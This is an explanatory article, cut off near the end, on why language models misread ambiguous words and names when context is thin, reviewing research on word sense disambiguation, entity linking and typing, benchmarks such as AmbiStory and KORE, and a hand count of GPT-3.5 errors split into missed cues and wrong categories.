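# Why language models misread ambiguous words and names when context is thin: missed cues and wrong categories

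## Word senses, named entities and categories: what a model has to decide

Many words have more than one meaning, and many names refer to more than one person or thing. "Bank" can mean the side of a river or a place that holds money. "Mercury" can be a planet, a chemical element or a singer. Readers rarely notice that they are choosing a meaning, because the rest of the sentence usually makes it clear. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) gives the example "Mercury completes an orbit in 88 days", where "orbit" rules out the element and the singer. A cue is anything in a text that makes one reading more likely than another.

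Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In every sentence they process, they have to choose among possible meanings of words and names. They mostly choose correctly, but when a sentence has only one or two cues, a model can miss the cue that matters or take a name for the wrong kind of thing. Researchers study these errors through three tasks: identifying the meaning of a word, the individual behind a name, and the kind of thing a name refers to.

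### Three tasks

Word sense disambiguation is the task of choosing which meaning a word has in a particular sentence. A word sense is one of the meanings that a dictionary or other inventory lists for a word. *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* (Navigli, 2026) illustrates the task with five senses of "shot", including an injection, a throw at a basket and a small glass of whisky.

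Entity disambiguation is the task of matching a name in a text to the right entry in a database of entities. An entity is a particular person, place, organisation, event or product, and a mention is the words that name it in the text. Each database entry has a name and usually a short description. If the program must also find the mentions first, researchers call the task entity linking.

In entity typing, a model only has to decide what kind of thing a mention refers to. The categories may be as broad as person, place and organisation. Fine-grained typing, the subject of *Improving Fine-grained Entity Typing with Entity Linking* (2019), uses a much larger set of labels, and the right label may depend on the mention's context as well as on the name.

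In the sentence "Washington crossed the Delaware in 1776", word sense disambiguation determines that "crossed" means "went over" and not "betrayed". Entity typing labels "Washington" as a person. Entity disambiguation picks out George Washington from a list that might also include the actor Denzel Washington, the capital and the state. The category "person" rules out the capital and the state, and the date rules out the actor.

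Several systems use categories this way. *DeepType* (2018) resolves "Jaguar" by first predicting whether the mention refers to an animal or a road vehicle, which can then determine the entity. Onoe and Durrett (2019), in *Fine-Grained Entity Typing for Domain Independent Entity Linking*, train one model to predict a set of Wikipedia categories from the mention and its sentence, then score each possible entity against that set. They use categories because few texts mention a rare piece of software, but many mention software of some kind, so a model can learn what mentions of software look like in a sentence and apply that to a product it has rarely seen.

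Pons, Bilalli and Queralt (2025), in *Knowledge Graphs for Enhancing Large Language Models in Entity Disambiguation*, apply the idea to a language model without training it further. Their program arranges the possible entities in a tree of categories and finds the lowest category that contains them all. It prompts the model to choose the branch below that category that fits the mention, deletes the other branches, and repeats until one entity is left. If "Justin" appears near "MTV awards", the model should choose musician over politician, which removes Justin Trudeau from the list. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the program averaged 81.1% of the best attainable score over ten test collections, against 75.4% when the model chose directly from a list of names. Part of the gain came from descriptions of the entities, which the program also shows the model once the categories no longer separate them.

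Choosing a wrong category early removes the branch that contains the right entity. Pons and colleagues therefore have the model check the last remaining entity. If the model rejects it, the program goes back to asking about the entities themselves.

### Dictionaries of senses, databases of entities

For English words, the standard inventory is WordNet, a lexical database that gives each sense a definition and often synonyms and example phrases. It lists 17 senses for the noun "field", including a piece of cleared land, usually enclosed, a stretch of level open land, and a place where armies have fought. The first two are close in meaning, and many sentences about the countryside would fit both. An inventory's granularity is how finely it divides meanings, and WordNet's is fine. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) compared WordNet with five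 professional dictionaries on 100 words with several meanings. WordNet averaged 4.44 senses per word, compared with 3.24 for the dictionaries.

The counterpart for names is a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities and sorts the entities into categories, with narrow categories inside broad ones. In DBpedia, which takes its contents from Wikipedia, the categories narrow from species to eukaryote, person, artist and then musician. YAGO also draws on Wikipedia, but its categories are much finer. Pons and colleagues cite figures of 819,292 categories for YAGO and 760 for DBpedia, with a roughly similar number of entities in each. The choice of graph therefore affects which distinctions a model can make. For example, YAGO lists Barcelona as both a place and an organisation, while DBpedia lists it only as a place.

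### How the question reaches the model

Most tests give the model a candidate set, the list of senses or entities it must choose from. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (2025), Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues show the model a sentence in which someone hears parts of a building cracking overhead, then four definitions of "building": the structure, the act of constructing, the construction trade, and the people inside. The model has to repeat the right definition. Philippov and colleagues number the senses and ask for the number, which makes the answer easy to check by machine.

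The sense inventory lists the possible meanings of a word, but someone has to build the list of candidates for a name, because a database may hold millions of entities and no prompt can show them all. The usual method starts by counting, for example, how many of the Wikipedia links that display the text "Washington" lead to the president and how many lead to the city. Other methods use lists of aliases or look for similar spellings. *Beyond Single-Negative Preference* (2026) describes a newer approach for historical texts, in which a language model proposes names that the mention might stand for and the program keeps those that exist in the database.

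Any method that chooses an entity from a list of candidates will fail if the right one isn't on the list. The candidate lists that Pons and colleagues used with YAGO limited the highest possible score to between 80 and 94 out of 100, depending on the collection. In ZESHEL, a test set drawn from fan-written encyclopedias about fictional worlds and other subjects, the standard lists hold 64 candidates per mention but include the right one only 68% of the time. Haffoudhi and colleagues follow the custom of scoring only the mentions whose right answer is on the list, so their ZESHEL scores measure how well a method chooses among candidates, but not how well it finds them.

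A list may give names alone or add descriptions, which matter most for entities that were rare in the model's training data. Two obscure people with the same name are hard to tell apart by name alone. Definitions also help with words. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Disambiguate Swedish Words?* (2024), every model did better with written definitions of the senses than with the related words that a Swedish lexicon uses to identify them. Asking the models to write the missing definitions themselves seemed to help the weaker ones, but the score of the best model, GPT-4o, stayed about the same on the main test.

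Without a list of options, the model has to explain the word in its own phrasing or name the entity itself. A list makes the task easier. As Philippov and colleagues point out, the model only has to choose among the senses, not recall which ones exist, and a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The list also sets how finely to distinguish senses. *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which "club" appears in two sentences, once meaning a sporting or social club and once a body that makes administrative decisions. The human annotators counted these as one meaning, an organised group, but the model counted two because it had no list showing how fine a distinction the annotators had in mind.

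Zhou and colleagues asked six openly available models whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, with and without a list of its candidate senses. The list raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 81.0% with broad senses and from 67.7% to 71.9% with WordNet's fine senses. They caution that some of the gain may come from the extra information about the word in the definitions. The models were fairly old by 2026, and stronger ones may need the list less.

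Models can score higher when they explain a word freely than when they choose its sense from a list. When Meconi and colleagues had two models explain words in context, human judges accepted up to 98% of the explanations. The judges asked whether an explanation conveyed the word's meaning, which it can do without choosing between two neighbouring WordNet senses. The two kinds of score therefore measure different things, and neither corrects the other.

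### Scores, and what a guess is worth

Researchers score a model by comparing its answers with gold labels, the answers treated as correct in the test set. Human annotators usually supply these labels. Accuracy is the share of items the model gets right.

Accuracy is enough when the model must answer every item. Some tests let it decline. The prompt in *It's All About the Confidence* (2026), a study of names in historical documents, warns the model that the list may not include the right entity and tells it to return an empty answer if no candidate fits with high confidence. Two further measures then become useful. Precision is the share of the given answers that are right, and recall is the share of all items that the model answered correctly. F1 combines them:

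F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a text has ten mentions, and a model answers eight of them, six correctly. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, recall is 6/10, or 60%, and F1 is about 67%. If the model had also guessed at the two it skipped and got one right, it would have seven of ten correct, and precision, recall, F1 and accuracy would all be 70%. The four are always equal when a model gives one answer to every item and each item has one gold label, which is why papers on word senses use "accuracy" and "F1" almost interchangeably.

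A score is hard to interpret without a simple baseline to compare it with. In word sense disambiguation, the baseline is to ignore the sentence and always pick the word's most frequent sense. *FEWS* (Blevins, Joshi and Zettlemoyer, 2021) defines this as the candidate sense that occurs most often as the correct one in the training data. WordNet orders senses by frequency, so one can simply take the first. Researchers were already comparing their systems with "always pick sense 1" in the 1990s, as in *Integrating Multiple Knowledge Sources to Disambiguate Word Sense*.

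The rule of always choosing the most common sense scores a surprisingly high 61.6% on the 4,861 items of the test set that Philippov and colleagues released. A model that scores 65% on that set might have made almost no use of the sentences. The rule fails on every item where the writer meant a rarer sense, so those items show whether a model used the context at all.

Names, like words, can have one meaning that is more common than the others. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) describes a database whose linking tool had recorded "Mercury" as the planet 53 times and as the Roman god 16 times. Given a text that mentioned both, the tool still linked the mythological mention to the god. A rule that always chose the more frequent meaning would have linked both mentions to the planet.

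### Where the choice matters

Search engines, question-answering systems and anyone who turns text into a database have to identify which entity a page or query is about. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski built the database behind GPTKB 2.0 by asking a language model for facts (*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, 2026), and found that names make poor identifiers. If the program files everything about "Munich" under one entry, it merges the Bavarian capital with the 2005 film *Munich* and lists the film's cast under the city. The finished database holds about 1.6 million entities, 131,990 of which share their name with at least one other.

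A program that removes personal names from medical or court records needs only the category of each name. It has to distinguish Jordan the patient from Jordan the country, but it doesn't have to identify which Jordan the patient is. If it misses a person's name, it exposes somebody's identity, and if it mistakes a country for a person, it deletes information from the record.

Translation is the oldest of these uses. The mathematician Warren Weaver raised the problem of ambiguous words in a 1949 memorandum on machine translation. The problem persists because another language may need a different word for each sense of "shot". Navigli cites a benchmark of ambiguous words on which GPT-4 gave a suitable translation about 70% of the time, and about 60% in some languages.

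Navigli concludes that word sense disambiguation is still worth studying as a task of its own because it tests how well a model handles word meaning. The case against it is that language models now resolve most ambiguity while translating or answering, so nobody needs a separate component to label senses. Navigli accepts much of this, but points out that models still do worse on rare senses, in specialised subject areas and in languages other than English. A fluent translation with a good overall score can hide all three weaknesses.

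Some of the evidence for that argument is dated, because it comes largely from GPT-4, GPT-4o and models of their generation. The best models of 2026 choose the right WordNet sense about 95% of the time on the test set of Philippov and colleagues. However, the argument does not depend on low average accuracy, because a model that scores 95% could still make most of its errors on rare senses. Checking for this requires knowing which sense the writer meant and which one the model chose.

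## Thin context: weak evidence and sentences with no answer

To judge a model's wrong choice, we need to know how much evidence the text gave it. A context is thin when its cues are few or weak, and its length is a poor guide to that. The earlier sentence "Mercury completes an orbit in 88 days" has only seven words, but "orbit" shows that Mercury is the planet. A thirty-word story in *AmbiStory* (Gehring and Roth, 2025) gives much weaker evidence for the meaning of "shots". Emma feels overwhelmed after a long week and decides on Saturday to do something about it. The story ends with "She took three shots that day." The shots could be drinks or photographs.

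### Weighing a cue against a prior

How far a cue should move a reader depends on how likely each reading was beforehand and on how much better the cue fits one reading than the other. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how many times more likely one reading is than another before the reader considers the surrounding text. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the cue would appear if the first reading were right than if the second were. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which are how many times more likely the first reading is after the reader considers the cue.

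Take "Tiger lost the US Open", a sentence from a study of disambiguation errors. There is a US Open in tennis and another in golf. Suppose that writers who mention "the US Open" mean the tennis tournament three times as often as the golf one. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The prior odds are then 3 to 1 for tennis, or 1/3 for golf. Suppose also that a writer is 50 times as likely to name "Tiger" as the loser when the tournament is golf, because of Tiger Woods. Then:

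odds of golf = 1/3 × 50 ≈ 16.7

That is a probability of 16.7/17.7, or about 94%. If a model weights the same cue at only 2 to 1, the odds of golf are 1/3 × 2, or 2/3. The probability of golf then falls to 40%, making tennis more likely.

A model that answers "tennis" has given the name "Tiger" too little weight against the prior, though it may have learned who Tiger Woods is. Any weight below 3 produces the same answer, so we can't tell from the answer alone whether the model ignored the name or gave it almost enough weight.

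If the cues in a text are independent given the reading, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose the sentence were "Tiger lost the US Open by a stroke on the final hole", and the model gave "Tiger", "stroke" and "hole" a likelihood ratio of 2 each. The odds of golf would be 1/3 × 8, or about 2.7, and the model would choose golf with 73% confidence. In practice the gain would be smaller, because "stroke" and "hole" tend to occur together. A model that underrates every cue can therefore still do well on ordinary text, where several cues usually agree, but make mistakes when the reading depends on one word.

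The formula is useful as a standard for what a careful reader should conclude from a given amount of evidence. Language models may or may not do this arithmetic internally.

### Sentences that leave the reading open

"Tiger lost the US Open" gives little context, but its one cue is strong enough to show who Tiger is. The same study of errors includes a longer sentence that is much harder to resolve: "Justin, Stefani and Kate are among the most popular people both on MTV and ..." "MTV" again makes Justin Trudeau unlikely, but the sentence gives almost no basis for choosing between Justin Bieber and Justin Timberlake, both singers who have been popular on MTV and Twitter. It also leaves unclear whether "Stefani" means Gwen Stefani or Lady Gaga, whose real name is Stefani Germanotta.

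In the formula, the likelihood ratio between the two singers is close to 1, so the posterior odds are about the same as the prior odds. A sentence like this is underdetermined, meaning that even a careful reader cannot tell from its cues which reading is correct.

If a reader has to answer anyway, the best choice is the likelier reading. Suppose Bieber is the right answer in 60% of such sentences and Timberlake in 40%. A reader who always chooses Bieber is right 60% of the time. A reader who randomly chooses Bieber 60% of the time and Timberlake 40% is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). No strategy beats 60%, so even an ideal reader gets two in five of these sentences wrong. A test with one gold label per name will mark those answers as errors, even though the reader may have made the best possible use of the context.

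Choosing the reading that is more common in general is a mistake in the "Tiger" sentence but the right policy in the "Justin" sentence. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to read each sentence and judge what its cues support, because a list of a model's wrong answers doesn't include that information.

### What the surrounding sentences add

Some sentences are ambiguous on their own but clear in their passage. Philippov and colleagues give the example "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", where "study" could mean the research or the document that presents it. The next sentence in the source refers to "the report", which suggests that "study" means the document.

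They compared two prompts to see how much such help improves recent models' results. The minimal prompt shows the model only the sentence that contains the target word. The rich prompt adds the five sentences before it and the one after. At the same reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 improved from 94.2% to 95.2% with the rich prompt, making about a sixth fewer errors, and Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 91.8% to 94.2%, making over a quarter fewer. The rich prompt did better in all eleven comparisons, though Kimi K2.5 gained only 0.3 points.

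The extra sentences may not explain the whole difference in accuracy, because the prompts differ in other ways. The rich one also lists synonyms, more usage examples and WordNet's internal code for each sense, and it requires a structured answer instead of a plain number. Philippov and colleagues added the rich prompt's features to the minimal prompt one at a time, using two open models from Google, Gemma 4 26B and Gemma 4 31B. The extra sentences alone raised accuracy by 0.91 points on the smaller model and 0.78 on the larger, more than any other feature. Synonyms came next, with 0.72 and 0.54. The structured answer format lowered accuracy by about a point. The extra sentences and synonyms together closed 75% of the gap between the two prompts on the smaller model and 94% on the larger.

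Nobody has run the same breakdown on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, so it's unclear how much of Claude's 2.4-point gain came from context. Still, one sentence is usually enough. GPT-5.5 was right on 94.2% of the words without seeing any neighbouring sentence, so it can have missed only a few because, like "study", they depend on the next line.

This result is weak evidence about accuracy on messages, headlines, search queries and short sentences like "Tiger lost the US Open", which give less context than the test does. Most of the test items come from full sentences of edited prose, such as newspaper text, which often have several cues each. The test also has few sentences without an answer, because the corrected answer key leaves out those that the expert reviewers could not settle.

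### "May" and "must" in isolation

The meaning of some words often depends on the conversation around them. "Alex must be at school" can state an obligation if Alex's parents won't let him skip class, or a belief if a parent has just found his bedroom empty. "May" can similarly express permission or possibility. Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026) used these two verbs in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* to test language models with and without context.

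"May" and "must" suit this purpose because their most common senses differ. In the mostly written American English that earlier researchers counted, "may" expresses belief or possibility 83% of the time, while "must" expresses obligation 84% of the time. A model that leans towards belief for both verbs is therefore not following frequency.

Başar and colleagues examined the vector, a list of numbers, with which a model represents "may" or "must" in a given sentence, rather than asking the model questions. For each sense, they averaged the vectors from a set of example sentences to get a typical vector. They counted a new sentence as correct if its vector was closer to the typical vector for the right sense than to the one for the other sense, so guessing would score 50%.

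The table gives the results for the three larger models. The isolated sentences come from European Parliament debates and film subtitles. The sentences with context come from a brain-imaging experiment. Each has an introductory sentence written to suggest one sense, and 25 adults checked that it did.

| Model and test | "May": belief (common) | "May": permission (rare) | "Must": obligation (common) | "Must": belief (rare) |
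|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, isolated | 99% | 26% | 99% | 8% |
| GPT-2, with context | 95% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Pythia, isolated | 99% | 27% | 98% | 19% |
| Pythia, with context | 100% | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| RoBERTa, isolated | 99% | 95% | 95% | 87% |
| RoBERTa, with context | 100% | 100% | 93% | 95% |

Without context, GPT-2 and Pythia were almost always right when a word had its common meaning and usually wrong when it had its rare one. With a helpful introduction, the difference nearly disappeared. Both models leaned heavily towards reading "must" as obligation in the isolated sentences, even though these included more cases of belief (637) than of obligation (417), so the makeup of the test can't explain that result.

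RoBERTa did well on the same isolated sentences, so most of them must contain usable cues. Başar and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction in which the models process text. GPT-2 and Pythia work from left to right, so their vector for "must" reflects only the words before it, which is less context than the full sentence provides. RoBERTa also uses the words after it, and a following "be" or "have" is often a good sign that the speaker is expressing a belief. Chatbots also work from left to right, but they process the whole sentence before answering a question about it, so this limitation need not affect their answers.

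The two collections differ in more than context, and the isolated sentences were labelled by an automatic method that makes some mistakes. A cleaner comparison comes from recordings of mothers playing with their children, where the researchers tested the same sentences with and without up to five preceding adult utterances. For "must" in the sense of belief, the added context raised GPT-2's score from 26% to 75% and Pythia's from 58% to 77%. Contrary to the frequency pattern, GPT-2 scored only 27% without context on "may" in the sense of belief, the sense it should have favoured. There were just 16 such sentences, so this may be due to chance.

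Four much smaller models, trained on only a few million words of either speech to children or Wikipedia text, showed no consistent preference for the more common meaning and made little use of context. Models therefore seem to learn to follow frequency only when they are trained on enough text. The frequencies are estimates from other collections of text, since nobody has counted the senses of "may" and "must" in the models' own training data. The models are also small and old by current standards. The largest, Pythia, has 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). The study doesn't show whether the best models of 2026 rely on frequency in the same way when the context gives no clues.

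### Do models notice that a story is undecided?

Choosing a word's common meaning is reasonable when the text doesn't settle which meaning is intended, but a good reader would also notice the ambiguity. Most tests can't show whether a model recognizes it, because they accept only one meaning as correct. Gehring and Roth built AmbiStory to measure this by having the model rate how plausible a given meaning is from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 means that the meaning is impossible in the story, 3 that it is about as plausible as another, and 5 that it is the only possible one.

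Gehring and Roth took pairs of senses from a collection of puns, since a pun needs a word that fits the same sentence in two ways. Paid volunteers wrote a sentence in which both senses were plausible, and GPT-4o wrote three sentences to go before it that didn't settle which sense was meant. Two other people each wrote an ending, one for each sense, and a third version of the story has no ending. This produced 1,899 stories from 633 beginnings. Each story has two senses to rate, which makes 3,798 items, and at least five people rated each item. The paper reports 19,049 ratings, but its online abstract gives 19,701. *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026), by a team that later worked with the data, lists 3,864 items, so slightly different versions seem to have circulated.

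About half of all human ratings were 1 or 5 and only 15% were 3, so people did not simply answer "3" whenever a story was ambiguous. In a story about a hotel with "pretty lousy" blankets and no further information, every rater gave the sense "very bad" a 5, and "infested with lice" got a 2 or 3. People, too, rely on a word's more common meaning when the text gives them little else. The raters also disagreed a good deal. In 17–18% of the items that Islam and Erana (2026) examined in *COGNAC at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, one person had called a sense impossible and another had called it the only possible one.

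Gehring and Roth compared models with the average human rating in two ways. The first is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the items in the same order as people and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The second is the share of items on which the model's rating falls within one standard deviation of the human average, or within 1 point if the standard deviation is less than 1. This second measure is lenient, since a model gets credit for answering 2 or 4 when people average 3, and a program that always answers 4 scores 55.8%.

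The best model Gehring and Roth tried, DeepSeek-V3, reached a correlation of 0.77 and an accuracy of 81.6%. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 had similar correlations and accuracies of about 76%. As a ceiling, they compared the best human rater in each group with the others, which gave a correlation of 0.83 and an accuracy of 89.2%.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, showed the clearest sign of failing to register ambiguity. On stories without an ending, the average human rating rounded to 3 in 27% of cases. Llama answered 3 in only 0.5% of cases and almost always chose 2 or 4, leaning one way or the other even where people were evenly split. Further training on AmbiStory raised its share of 3s on these stories to 16%. With four worked examples in the prompt, the training also raised its accuracy from 69% to 80%, although the test used none of the words from the training stories.

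Gehring and Roth also report that most models did worse on stories without endings, while people disagreed about as much with endings as without. They suggest that models lack the common sense to fill in the gaps. GPT-4o fell from 77.5% to 71.3% without an ending, but the average drop across models was only about 2 points, and o3 did slightly better without endings. Only about 310 of the test items lack an ending, which is too few to conclude much from such a small difference.

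Newer systems come much closer to the human averages. In early 2026, AmbiStory was the basis of one of the tasks at SemEval, where research teams compete by testing their systems on the same data. According to Islam and Erana, the winning team reached an accuracy of 93% and a correlation of 0.86, both above Gehring and Roth's human ceiling. Their entry, which averaged the ratings of six models under three different prompts, came fourth with 88% and 0.83. When they added four more models after the competition, its scores rose to 92% and 0.85.

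An average of many models can score high even if no single model recognised the ambiguity. If one model answers 2 and another 4, their average is 3, the same as if both had rated the senses equally plausible. Islam and Erana's best single model, GPT-5 mini, scored 86% and 0.78 on the test stories, below the best human raters on both measures. With a careful prompt from another team (*NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, 2026), GPT-4o alone reached 79% and 0.73, about the same as a year earlier. The human ceiling also compares one person with only a few others, which gives an average of ten models an advantage over it.

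Islam and Erana got better results when they showed the models both senses together instead of asking about each one separately. A model given only "a small drink of liquor" has to generate the other meanings of "shot" itself before it can judge whether the story is ambiguous. With both senses shown, the average combined score of ten models on the development stories rose from 0.72 to 0.74, and GPT-5 nano's score rose from 0.74 to 0.80. Guiding the models through five steps of reasoning lowered the average to 0.69.

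### Asking or guessing

A chatbot has an option that most tests don't offer: it can ask which reading the user meant. Asking takes the user's time, so it makes sense only when

chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

If a wrong guess is ten times as bad for the user as having to answer a question, the model should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 10%. With the invented numbers from earlier, a model that weighs "Tiger" properly has a 6% chance of being wrong, so it should answer without asking. With two Justins at 60% and 40%, it should ask, because even the better guess has a 40% chance of being wrong.

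Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection in which annotators have marked the ambiguous questions and written out their possible meanings. Of these, 575 were ambiguous. Some are ambiguous because of a shared name, such as "Who is Ben Stone?", and others because of a missing date, place or version, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film. Su and Cardie first asked the models to answer the questions, and separately asked them whether each one was ambiguous.

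When Su and Cardie asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When the models had to answer the questions instead, they almost never mentioned the ambiguity, and typically over 95% of their responses contained an answer. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer. The passages also made the models more likely to judge a question unambiguous, but did not help them recognise the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treat a supporting passage as a sign that the question has an answer.

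They call this knowing without showing, and think training causes it because human raters reward answers that seem helpful. The gap between the two tests is large, but "knowing" may be too strong a word. Most of the models also labeled many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their success on the ambiguous ones came from a general tendency to say yes. The prompts in the answering test may also have discouraged questions, since they included an instruction to answer. The 5% figure may not hold for the models of late 2026, because the models tested were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5, Qwen2.5 and others from that period or earlier.

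A model may also give no clarifying question because it has learned only one reading. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has learned about both films should detect the ambiguity, but one that has learned about only the later film has no second answer to compare with the first, so it treats the question as clear. In the odds formula, a reading that a model has never learned starts with a probability of zero, and no cue can raise it.

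Tang and colleagues test which readings of a question are part of a model's knowledge. They first have the model list every plausible answer, several times over. For each answer, the model rewrites the question so that only that answer fits, for example by adding "1967 animated film". It then answers the rewritten question several times without seeing the original answer. If it reliably gives the original answer again, they count that reading as known. This check guards against answers the model made up while producing a long list.

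Larger models had learned more of the valid answers to the AmbigQA questions, but even the strongest one tested had learned far fewer, on average, than the annotators had found. Training a model to generate clarifying questions more often would help with the readings it has already learned, but for the rest, it would first have to learn that the other film or the other Justin exists.

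## Missed cue and wrong category: the distinction and its first count

A model that has learned about both tournaments called the US Open can still choose the wrong one. Pons and colleagues read through GPT-3.5's errors in one of their experiments and traced them to two failures. In some cases the model had missed information in the text (a missed cue), and in others it had taken the name for the wrong kind of thing (a wrong category). They presented the work at a conference in November 2024 and used a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so their numbers are out of date. The distinction is still useful, though it needs some revision.

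### Narrowing a list by category

The errors came from the program that has GPT-3.5 narrow down a list of candidates by category. Each list starts with ten candidates, whose categories come from YAGO. A candidate can belong to several categories. Justin Timberlake, for example, is both a musician and an actor. The program drops any category that contains only one narrower category, because a question about it would not separate the candidates.

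What the model has to answer in each round depends on what the next level of the category tree contains:

- If there are only categories, the model chooses one or answers "None". After "None", it chooses among the candidates themselves, with a description of each.
- If there are only entities, the model chooses one of them. The prompt includes up to 250 characters of each one's Wikipedia description.
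- If there are both, the model chooses one of the categories or "Other", which stands for all the entities outside them.

Reaching a single candidate took 2.2 rounds on average, and about a quarter of the mentions needed only one.

The mixed case can go wrong even when the model answers sensibly. In a sentence that begins "As governor, Reagan raised taxes", the gold label for "governor" is the general entry for the office. In YAGO, that entry was next to a category called "head of government", which contained more specific entries such as Governor of California. The model chose the category, which fits the sentence well, and the program deleted the gold entry.

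### Short texts and long ones

Pons and colleagues ran the program on ten test collections but sorted the errors from only the two smallest, KORE and ACE2004. KORE has 50 hand-made texts with 144 mentions. The texts average 76 characters, less than half the average for any other collection. *KORE50* (2024) says they cover celebrities, music, business, sports and politics, and are hard mainly because they give only part of a person's name. One reads "David and Victoria added spice to their marriage." The two first names together suggest the Beckhams, and "spice" hints at Victoria's old band, the Spice Girls. ACE2004 has 257 mentions in 35 news texts, which are about thirty times as long as KORE's.

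On KORE, GPT-3.5 reached an F1 of 68.2 with a plain prompt, which asked it to pick directly from the list of names, and 71.8 with the category method. Most of that gain reflects a rise in the highest attainable score from 76.5 to 79.6, apparently because the scoring leaves out mentions whose entity is missing from YAGO. GPT-3.5 reached 89.3% of the attainable score with the plain prompt and 90.1% with the category method, a difference of about one mention. On ACE2004, the shares were 93.4% and 94.0%. The category method gained far more on some of the other collections, so its overall average was nearly six points higher.

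Short texts were not especially hard for GPT-3.5. With the plain prompt, it did much better on KORE than across all ten collections, where it averaged 75.4% of the attainable score. The people in KORE are mostly famous, which must have helped. ReFinED, a specialised program trained on over 100 million Wikipedia mentions, did worse on KORE, scoring 64.4% there and 82.6% overall.

### Twenty-one errors

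Pons and colleagues found 21 errors in the two collections and sorted them by hand:

| What went wrong | Errors | Example or detail |
|---|---|---|
| The model missed context | 5 | "Tiger lost the US Open": it failed to choose the golf tournament |
| The model chose a wrong category | 7 | Fox Sports: it chose a TV programme instead of a TV channel |
| The sentence was ambiguous | 5 | "The Isle of Wight festival in 1970" could mean the festival or that year's edition |
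| The knowledge graph was wrong | 3 | Two entities lacked a category and one had the wrong category |
| The gold label was wrong | 1 | "Onassis married Kennedy": the label for "Onassis" was Jacqueline, not Aristotle |

Only the 12 errors in the first two rows come from the model. When the graph is wrong, the model can choose the right category and still eliminate the right entity. For example, DBpedia lists the Bounty chocolate bar as an architectural structure, so a model that correctly chooses "food" would eliminate it.

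Pons and colleagues then gave the 12 sentences to two stronger models. GPT-4 got 8 right and Mistral Large got 7, which fits their earlier suggestion that better reasoning might solve such errors. However, the test could only show improvement, because it left out the sentences that GPT-3.5 had got right and a newer model might get wrong. Pons and colleagues also don't report which sentences each model corrected, so we can't tell whether missed cues or wrong categories were easier to fix. Much newer models still choose wrong categories. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reports that models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to misclassify a person's name if it resembled the name of a place or a syndrome.

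### What 12 errors can show

Missed cues make up 5 of the 12 errors, or 42%. If the 12 were a random sample of the errors GPT-3.5 makes with this method, Wilson's formula, which suits small samples, would give a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 68% for the true share. That range includes 50%, so 12 errors are too few to show that wrong categories are more common than missed cues.

The interval also leaves out any disagreement about how to sort the errors. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) gave several experts the same published description of an error type and asked them to find the errors it covered. The experts' groups ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors. Those errors came from answering questions about a passage, but sorting errors in names takes similar judgement. If another reader decided that two of the five ambiguous sentences contained a usable cue, missed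 cues would rise to 7 of 14. Pons and colleagues don't mention a second reader.

It is also unclear how many of the 12 errors come from thin context. Pons and colleagues don't split them by collection, but their scores allow a rough estimate. On KORE the method fell 7.8 points short of the attainable score, or about 11 errors in 144 mentions. On ACE2004 it fell 5.6 points short, or about 14 errors in 257 mentions. Together that makes about 25 errors, more than the 21 they counted, so the estimate can't be exact, but it suggests that around half of the errors or more came from ACE2004's long news texts. The Fox Sports sentence must be one of these, because it isn't among KORE's fifty. A long article can still say little about a particular name, but the published count doesn't identify such cases.

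The ratio of 5 to 7 also depends on which names the collections contain. KORE has many people known only by a first name or surname, and a model that confuses two people has still chosen the right category. A model has more chances to choose the wrong category in texts with more companies, teams and broadcasters. Bast, Hertel and Prange (2023), in *A Fair and In-Depth Evaluation of Existing End-to-End Entity Linking Systems*, found strong biases in all the widely used test collections for linking names, which is another reason not to expect the same ratio elsewhere.

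The method probably adds category errors. In this program, the model often has to state a category before it sees any descriptions, which it never has to do when picking from a list of names. If it answered each category question correctly 97% of the time, the right entity would still be on the list only 94% of the time after two questions.

A fair comparison would require sorting the plain prompt's errors in the same way, but Pons and colleagues only describe one frequent kind, where the model gave the context too much weight. For example, it took "Phoenix" in a basketball story to mean the team instead of the city.

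Both kinds of failure were rare for the model. Twelve errors in 401 mentions is 3%. Many more mentions failed because the right entity was not on the list. On KORE, that happened with about a fifth of the mentions, which is more than all 21 errors in the count, so Pons and colleagues must have left those cases out of it.

### One mistake, two labels

One mistake can be both "missed context" and "wrong category", because the first label describes why the model went wrong and the second describes the kind of wrong answer it gave.

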